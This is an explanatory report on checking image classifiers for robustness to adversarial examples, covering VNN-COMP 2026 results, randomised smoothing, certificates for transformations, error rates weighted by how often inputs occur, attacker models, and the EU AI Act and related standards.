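Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on a shared set of problems. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong result. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses a graphics processor to calculate linear bounds, adjusts their slopes to tighten them, and then branches. For smaller networks, it also uses mixed-integer programming. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second.

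The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four sets of image-classification problems. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Images and network | Weights per network | Problems | Proved robust | Adversarial example found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet, residual network | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
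| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the problems in the first three rows, left out images that a simple method could already certify, so the shares in those rows are not accuracies. The tools had 100 seconds per problem on these three sets.

VGG-16 is by far the largest network, but its problems ranged from letting one randomly chosen pixel change to letting all 150,528 values change. Proving that the answer stays the same is much easier for one pixel than for a whole image. The transformers are tiny by current standards and the budget was only 1/255, yet more than a third of their problems went unsolved. Transformers contain more kinds of curved function than ReLU networks do, and each kind needs its own bounds.

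Three traffic-sign networks did worse. Their weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 to save computing power. The 45 problems allowed changes of 1 to 15 levels per pixel value. No tool proved that any of the problems had no adversarial example, and α,β-CROWN found adversarial examples in 36 of them.

A proof can also be wrong because verification tools have bugs and because computers round numbers, which matters when a score is very close to zero. The organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer traced many of its incorrect results to a late bug in how the tool reported counterexamples.

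Some wrong proofs may go unnoticed. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team had removed from this set the images for which an attack could find an adversarial example, so a false claim of robustness would be hard to detect. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other sets. Ladner and colleagues would like tools to eventually supply proofs that a separate program can check.

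### What share of images can these tools certify?

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier gets right and for which a tool can prove that no adversarial example lies nearby. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and at most as high as the accuracy measured under an attack.

For one set of competition problems, Kaulen trained six networks to be easy to certify, using MTL-IBP, which includes interval bounds in the training loss. The verifier α,β-CROWN then spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images. The table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ budget. Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art.

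| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

If verification timed out on an image, that image may or may not be robust. The true robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network on the test images at 8/255 is therefore between 35.5% and 36.8%, a much narrower range than attacks alone could give.

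Making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy. The certifiable network gets more than 40% of unaltered images wrong, which would rule it out for most uses regardless of its robustness. At the same perturbation budget, the best network in Bunzel's survey has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under attack, though its true robust accuracy could be lower.

Larger networks can be harder to certify without being less robust. At 2/255, a wider version of the CIFAR-10 network had a higher clean accuracy (85.4%) but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. The tool ran out of time on another 14.3% of images, so the wider network's robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The narrower network's is at most 72.6%, so the results don't show which is more robust.

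### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can use any *base classifier*, preferably one trained on noisy images, and doesn't require reasoning about its layers. It builds a *smoothed classifier*, which returns the class that the base classifier gives most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the image.

Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives the most common class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation shorter than

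R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

in the ℓ2 norm can change the smoothed classifier's answer. As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels 99% of noisy copies "cat" and the other 1% "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. On a CIFAR-10 image, this radius covers a change of up to 5 levels out of 255 in every pixel value at once, or a larger change in fewer values.

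The proof asks how badly a perturbation of length d could affect the vote. Moving the image also moves the cloud of noisy copies around it, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily if d is small compared with σ. The worst possible base classifier would concentrate its 1% of errors on the side the cloud is moving towards, behind a flat boundary. Even then, the share of votes for "cat" would be at least

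Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

At d = 0.58, half the certified radius, "cat" still gets at least 88% of the vote. At d = 1.16, its guaranteed share falls to 50% and the certificate ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from pA and pB alone, because the classifier with the flat boundary would change its answer beyond that radius.

No one can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so a program estimates it:

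1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit on pA that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, use it as pA, set pB to 1 − pA and report the radius. Otherwise, report no certificate.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies are classified as "cat", the lower limit is about 98.9% and the radius is 1.15, slightly below 1.16. With 990 out of 1,000, the radius would be just under 1. The guarantee is statistical, since each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

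An attacker may still be able to make the smoothed classifier abstain often by adding a perturbation within the certified radius. In everyday use, the classifier takes far fewer samples than it does for certification, and it abstains when the vote is too close to call. The perturbation can't change which class has the most support, but it may bring the vote close to even.

### Why sampling works here

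Noise can be used to prove that a smoothed classifier has no errors near an image, even though random noise rarely finds the errors near an image in an ordinary network. The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, whose answer is a vote of the base classifier's predictions over a wide region around the image. The base classifier may have an adversarial example very close to the image, and smoothing neither finds nor removes it, but that one point doesn't decide the vote.

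In Ford and colleagues' panda example, the base classifier's nearest known error was only 0.024 from the picture. If the 0.1% of noisy copies labelled "miniature poodle" were the only errors in the noise, the smoothed classifier would have a certified radius of about 0.25, ten times that distance. Ford and colleagues' estimate used essentially the same formula but needed a roughly flat boundary, whereas the formula holds for the smoothed classifier whatever the boundary's shape.

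Sutton and colleagues object that methods which use random noise to detect or defend against attacks need exponentially more samples as the number of dimensions grows, because so few random perturbations change the classifier's answer.

This objection is valid against using noise to search for errors in the base classifier, but smoothing doesn't require finding any. If all the copies get the same label, the certified radius is as large as that number of samples allows. The exponential growth also depends on keeping the noise's total length fixed as the number of dimensions rises, whereas smoothing keeps σ fixed.

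Sutton and colleagues' basic theorem covers the case of a flat boundary, which a linear classifier with two classes has. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing such a base classifier leaves its answers unchanged and that R equals the true distance to the boundary. For example, if that distance is 0.5 and σ is 0.25, about 97.7% of noisy copies keep the original answer, and 100,000 copies are enough to certify a radius of 0.49, whether the image has 3,072 values or 150,528.

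The objection does contain some truth about cost, which rises steeply with R/σ. Even if every copy gets the same answer, 1,000 copies certify at most 2.5σ, 100,000 certify 3.8σ, and 10 million certify only 4.8σ. To certify a large radius, engineers therefore have to use stronger noise, which hides more of the picture. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the effect:

| ℓ2 radius | Best σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
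|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

These radii are small for such large images. A perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by a third of a level on a scale of 0 to 255, and one of length 3 changes each by about two levels. Certifying one image took 110 seconds on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, while an ordinary prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds.

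Later systems remove the noise from each copy before classifying it, so the classifier receives an image closer to an ordinary photograph. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) does this on ImageNet with a denoising network of 552 million weights and a classifier of 305 million, far more than most networks in the verification competition have. It also lets the noise level vary between images, and reports strong results at both small and large radii, which a single fixed level can't provide.

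According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the denoiser can introduce errors by misestimating the noise, which lowers accuracy at larger radii. Training the classifier to handle these errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST from 89.8% to 92.0% at a radius of 1.25.

### Certificates for blur, brightness and rotation

A pixel-by-pixel budget poorly describes what a camera does. Brightening a picture changes every pixel value, often by far more than 8 levels, but one number describes the whole change. That number has few settings, so it may be possible to test them all.

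Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, did this with a tool called VeriVis. Pixel values are whole numbers, so many slightly different settings produce exactly the same image, and the tool needs to classify only one image from each group. For a 299×299 picture, the numbers are manageable:

- **Brightness** has at most 511 settings, because the program adds a whole number from −255 to 255 to every value.
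- **Average blur**, which replaces each pixel with the mean of a square around it, has 298 settings, one for each size of square from 2×2 to 299×299.
- **Rotation** by up to 2 degrees either way has at most 95,496. The image changes only when the angle is large enough for some pixel to round to a new position.

The classifier passes on one of these images if its top answer is among its top k answers for the original picture, with k set by the tester. If it passes on all of them, this proves that the transformation cannot make it fail on that picture. VeriVis needs no access to the weights, so Pei and colleagues could test five commercial image-recognition services as well as ten neural networks.

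VeriVis verified an average of 31.7% of test images and found thousands of violations. Retraining networks on the failures reduced violations by up to 60.2%.

The same approach works for JPEG compression. Classifying a picture at all 100 or so quality settings proves what label the classifier gives it at each setting with that encoder. Ordinary domain testing that sweeps through every setting can therefore certify the results for each picture tested. Adversarial perturbations are too numerous to test this way. Even if each value in a CIFAR-10 image can only stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

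Enumeration also takes much more computation when conditions combine. Testing every brightness with every rotation in the example above would take up to 49 million classifications for one picture. Even then, the proof covers only the program's version of the change. VeriVis rotates a picture by moving whole pixels, whereas a tilted camera records a new blend of light in each pixel.

Verification tools can handle some of these changes without enumerating them. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns small camera movements in indoor scenes. Its designers work out the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement, and the tools then have to certify every image within those limits. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems, proving 93 and finding counterexamples for six. But the movements are tiny, such as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. The limits also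 treat pixels as independent, so they include many images that no camera movement could produce, which makes larger movements harder to certify.

In another set, a neural network slants handwritten digits before they reach the classifier, so the tool has to bound only that first network's few settings. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight. The proofs cover the slanted digits that the first network can draw, which may not include every slanted digit a person would write.

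Researchers have also extended smoothing to transformations such as brightness shifts, by varying the transformation at random instead of the pixels. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) cites several examples, including a method called TSS. Suppose a classifier takes a vote over random brightness shifts with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 99% of the votes are for "cat". Brightening the original picture moves the centre of those shifts, so the formula for R applies to the shift itself. It certifies any brightness change of up to 0.05 × 2.33 = 0.12, or about 30 levels out of 255, provided no pixel reaches the end of the scale.

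### What a certificate leaves open

A certificate applies to a single image. If 35.5% of a random sample of photographs have one, roughly the same share of new photographs from the same source should be certifiable, but the tool has to run on each photograph to find out which. That takes over a minute per photograph, which is too slow for a car's camera.

The proof does not cover changes outside the budget, even ones people would barely notice. Shifting a picture one pixel to the side can change pixel values along sharp edges by 100 levels or more, far beyond an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Likewise, a certificate for rotation does not cover blur.

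The certified answer can also be wrong. If a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", a tool may prove that the label stays "dog" for every image within the budget. Certified accuracy excludes such cases because the test images have known labels. A new image has no known label, so someone still has to check whether the answer is correct, even if a large certified radius shows that it is stable.

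## When does a missed adversarial example matter, and what do standards ask for?

Domain testing misses almost every adversarial example, but whether that makes it a bad test depends on where the classifier's images come from. Some reliability engineers weight each error by how often it will occur in use, which makes most adversarial examples negligible. Security researchers answer that an attacker chooses the image, so how often it occurs naturally doesn't matter.

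### Weighting errors by how often they occur

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, define a product's operational profile, or pattern of use, as a probability distribution over all possible inputs. They argue that testers who look for as many adversarial examples as possible waste much of their budget, because users will rarely or never encounter most of those examples. They cite Adams's 1984 study of conventional software, in which about a third of the bugs in some programs would have taken 5,000 years of ordinary use to appear.

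Testers should look for *operational adversarial examples*, which are those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. A realistic image may not qualify. For example, a car sold only in Singapore will almost never record a road under deep snow.

The proposed method has five steps:

1. Estimate the operational profile and build a set of images that follows it.
2. Choose starting images that are common in use and also likely to be near an error.
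3. Search around each one for errors, using the gradient of the loss but keeping the images natural.
4. Retrain the classifier on the errors.
5. Estimate how reliable the retrained classifier is, and repeat from step 2 until it is reliable enough.

Step 3 uses a search because simply drawing images from the profile finds few errors. Zhao and colleagues presented these steps as an initial design and reported no experiments. The first step is probably the hardest. Training sets often hold similar numbers of images from each class, but classes are rarely so balanced in real use, and the profile can change after release. Nobody can put a sound probability on every image either, so Zhao and colleagues propose estimating probabilities for small regions of image space and using naturalness as a rough guide within each region.

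### Turning the profile into a failure rate

Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the profile to calculate how often a classifier will be wrong. They divide the space of inputs into small cells, within which every input should have the same label. Let qᵢ be the probability that an input in use falls in cell i, and λᵢ the share of that cell, weighted by use, that the classifier gets wrong. The probability of an error on a random input is then

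p = q₁λ₁ + q₂λ₂ + … + qₙλₙ.

The same arithmetic works for coarser groups of images. Mandal and colleagues' plant classifier got 0.43% of clean pictures wrong and 32.67% of pictures at the third noise level. If 5% of farmers' pictures were that noisy and the rest were clean, the failure rate would be

0.95 × 0.43% + 0.05 × 32.67% = 2.04%,

and noise would cause four fifths of the errors. Now suppose every picture also has an adversarial example nearby, but such inputs make up only a billionth of each group in ordinary use. They would add at most a billionth to p.

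Dong and colleagues argue for this measure over the usual worst-case ones. Knowing whether any adversarial example exists doesn't let an engineer estimate how common errors are, and hardly any classifier will ever withstand every perturbation of every input. Some risk is also acceptable in every practical application, so it is enough to show that the probability of an error is below a required limit.

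That limit comes from a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers start with a safety target for the whole vehicle, such as being at least as safe as a human driver. They list the hazards, trace how failures of individual parts could combine to cause each one, and from this derive a limit for the classifier.

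Suppose a vehicle is allowed at most one collision in 10,000 missions, and one in 100 missions with a classification error ends in a collision. The classifier can then err in at most one mission in 100. If it classifies 1,000 pictures per mission and its errors are independent, it can get about one picture in 100,000 wrong. A tester using random sampling alone would need about 300,000 pictures without an error to show this.

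Dong and colleagues tested their methods on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The error rate on random images is a suitable measure for such vehicles as long as nobody is trying to fool their cameras.

### When an attacker picks the image

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Zhao and colleagues leave out malicious attackers. They explain in a footnote that an attacker's behaviour is hard to describe as a probability distribution over inputs.

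Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), argues in a dissenting passage that whether errors are easy to find, repeat reliably and work on many networks matters more for security than how much of image space they fill. The images that FGSM produces take up no volume in that space, so a random draw would never find one. But an undefended network still gets most of them wrong, and anyone with the gradient can make one.

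An attacker can be added to the failure rate. If attackers supply a share a of the images and succeed with probability s, the overall rate is

(1 − a) × p + a × s.

If attackers supplied 1% of the plant classifier's pictures and always succeeded, its failure rate would rise from p = 2.04% to about 3.0%. Adversarial examples that hardly ever occur naturally would then cause a third of all failures.

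Goodfellow considers it unrealistic in most cases to assume that an attacker is never present or always present. Goodfellow's paper reproduces a comparison in which a defended network made fewer errors overall than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The best CIFAR-10 figures from Bunzel's 2026 survey give a similar result. The most robust network gets 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% of attacked images wrong. The best ordinary classifier gets 0.5% of clean images wrong, and an attack would probably fool it every time. The robust network makes fewer errors overall only if attackers supply more than about 7.3% of the images.

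This break-even share assumes that all errors do equal harm. If one successful attack does as much harm as ten ordinary mistakes, the share falls to about 0.8%.

### Attackers rarely need invisible changes

The main argument of Gilmer and colleagues is aimed at research on defences. Most such papers assume that an attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The paper sorts attackers by what they are actually free to do:

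- **Invisible changes only.** The attacker must start from a given image and leave no visible trace.
- **Any change that keeps the content.** Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or add a border, because viewers will put up with it.
- **Any input that looks innocent.** A banned visitor can wear any disguise that the guards at the door don't notice.
- **Any input that carries a payload.** A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement.
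- **Any input at all.** A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything up to its camera.

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case of the first kind. In the usual example, an attacker subtly changes a stop sign so that a self-driving car misses it. But the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars also have to cope with signs blown over by the wind, so their designers can't rely on the classifier seeing every sign.

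In the simplest attack, the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. This takes an average of 200 random images against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and about 16 against the most robust one, so the more robust network is easier to fool this way.

The paper also includes a small experiment on MNIST with the best adversarially trained network, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget. Gilmer and colleagues ignored the budget and altered only background pixels, at least a few pixels away from the strokes, so people could still read every digit. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another attack, without access to the network's weights, they drew a line across the digit at a random angle and position, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error.

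They describe their scenarios as sketches, and an attacker may still prefer a subtle change because it takes longer to detect or is easier to deny. An attacker who is free to make any change that keeps the content can also make an invisible one. A test limited to small changes can therefore prove that a system is vulnerable to such an attacker, but a good score on that test is weak evidence that the system is safe.

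### A crop-disease app and a content filter

Weighting errors by frequency makes sense for a crop-disease app, because a farmer who photographs a sick plant wants the right diagnosis. No phone will produce invisible adversarial perturbations, so a tester who missed all of them would overlook almost none of the errors that farmers will see. The app's developers would do better to find out how dark and noisy farmers' pictures are than to search for these perturbations.

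This changes if money depends on the diagnosis. If an insurer paid out whenever the app found blight, some farmers would have a reason to cheat. The easiest way would be to photograph a neighbour's diseased plant. The app would diagnose the picture correctly, so neither a robustness test nor a certificate would prevent the fraud.

A failure rate based on past uploads is misleading for a filter that blocks banned pictures. People who want to get a picture through will keep altering it until one version passes, and can then tell others how they did it. The mix of uploads therefore changes in response to the filter's weaknesses, and an alteration absent last month may be common next month.

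A missed adversarial example matters here, but the usual search under an ℓ∞ budget covers only a small part of what uploaders can do. It leaves out visible alterations like those of Stimberg and colleagues. Adversarial training with a norm limit did not help against those alterations. A more useful test would start from banned pictures and search over crops, borders, overlays and filters as well as small perturbations.

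The test should also give the attacker only the attempts and access a real attacker would have. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a website may ban an account after its first banned upload, so an uploader may have only a few tries. The uploader may also have no access to the model's weights. The website can retrain its filter on the alterations it catches, whereas a car maker can't retrain its classifier during a journey.

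### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for ordinary disturbances and for attacks, and both apply only to *high-risk* systems. These include safety components of products such as medical devices and toys, and systems that pose a significant risk in listed areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. A crop-disease app would probably not count, and a website's content filter may not either.

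According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Paragraph 4 requires them to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised people who exploit a system's weaknesses. It names adversarial examples and requires providers to take measures against them "where appropriate".

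Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy, perturbation budget or test method. Providers must declare their system's accuracy and the metrics behind it, but they choose the metrics. The Act describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err and does not limit the size of the change, so this also covers visible alterations.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) match paragraph 4 with what researchers call non-adversarial robustness, which includes robustness to noise, and paragraph 5 with adversarial robustness. They read the duty in paragraph 4 as slightly stricter, because systems must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. They suggest this is because providers have more control over faults than over what attackers do. Both duties allow some remaining risk,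 and providers must take the state of the art into account.

Nolte and colleagues also warn that the choice of metric affects how robust a system appears. Researchers usually compare accuracy on unaltered and altered images, and the gap can look smaller under some accuracy metrics than others. Nolte and colleagues want technical standards to specify which metric a provider should use.

None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them with an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites the delay in technical standards among its reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the articles. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and on 2 August 2028 for those covered by product laws. Most systems already on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

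The amendment leaves the text of Article 15 unchanged but gives high-risk systems another way to meet its cybersecurity requirements. They can satisfy certain conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, a general EU law on the security of digital products. The Commission may also limit how Article 15 applies to some products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

### What the technical standards contain

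Providers who follow a standard the Commission has approved can presume they comply with the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice.

The standard closest to adversarial examples is prEN 18282, a draft that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released for comment in May 2026 under the title *Artificial intelligence* (2026). It supports paragraph 5 of Article 15. Its section on adversarial testing covers choosing the relevant attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker is assumed to know. Another section covers acceptance criteria. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, and providers may use other measures if they can justify them.

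The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which is narrower than the Act's wording. The draft separately defines model evasion as any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, which could include visible changes. Testers who used only the first definition could repeat the mistake Gilmer and colleagues describe.

Standards work on ordinary disturbances is at an earlier stage. The German standards body DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists a European standard on robustness as a project that began on 4 August 2026. CEN's draft *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on measuring the quality of computer vision systems' results, was open for comment from March to May 2026.

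The international series ISO/IEC 24029 deals specifically with the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which Europe adopted as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), is a background report on three families of methods:

- statistical methods, which measure performance on test data;
- formal methods, which prove properties such as the largest region around an input where the answer stays stable;
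- empirical methods, such as field trials and benchmarks.

Part 2, listed as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), is a draft on statistical methods. The series so covers proofs much more extensively than the AI Act does, but a methodology for proofs doesn't require anyone to produce one.

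In 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy that gives attacks and defences common names. The defences it lists against adversarial examples include adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. The guidance is voluntary and does not set a pass-or-fail test for products.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, covers dangerous behaviour caused by faults and inadequate outputs. Manufacturers set safety requirements for their own systems and support them with a safety argument. Deliberate attacks fall mainly under ISO/SAE 21434, a separate standard on vehicle cybersecurity.

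| Text | Ordinary disturbances | Attacks | Proofs | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Resilience required, no test named | Measures required where appropriate | Not mentioned | None |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | Not its subject | Adversarial testing | No guarantee against all attacks | Left to acceptance criteria |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Statistical and field methods | Not a separate family of methods | Methodology in Part 2 | No general pass mark |
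| NIST taxonomy | Not its subject | Classified and described | Described as a defence | None |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Part of the safety argument | Mainly left to another standard | Left to the manufacturer | Set for each system |

### Conditions of use that leave out what a network reacts to

Standards for self-driving vehicles increasingly call for detailed definitions of the conditions of use, including road types, weather and time of day. These definitions shape both the training data and the tests. Ryan and McDermid, safety engineers at the University of York, object in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that such descriptions rest on how people divide up the world, while a network receives only arrays of numbers. Fog and rain are difficult for people, but other conditions may cause the network more errors.

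They cite a widely used object detector, YOLOv5, which labelled street art on a building as a bus. A list of road conditions could easily leave out street art. They also cite the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car kept changing its classification of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the car also lost its record of where she was heading.

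Ryan and McDermid argue that adding more conditions and more data will fill only a few of the gaps and may give engineers false confidence. Their short position paper has no experiments, but its argument fits Geirhos and colleagues' finding that a network trained on one kind of noise can fail on another that looks much the same to people. A tester who listed "noise" as a single condition and sampled only one kind would have missed this failure. An operational profile would have the same gap, since a probability for "noisy pictures" is of little use if the network gets nearly all of one kind right and nearly all of another wrong.

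They propose that engineers query the trained network to find out which conditions it handles, then decide whether to retrain it, monitor for the gaps or protect against them elsewhere in the vehicle. They are unsure how feasible this is. Engineers would have to translate the network's numerical patterns into terms a safety analysis can use, and check them again whenever retraining changed the network.
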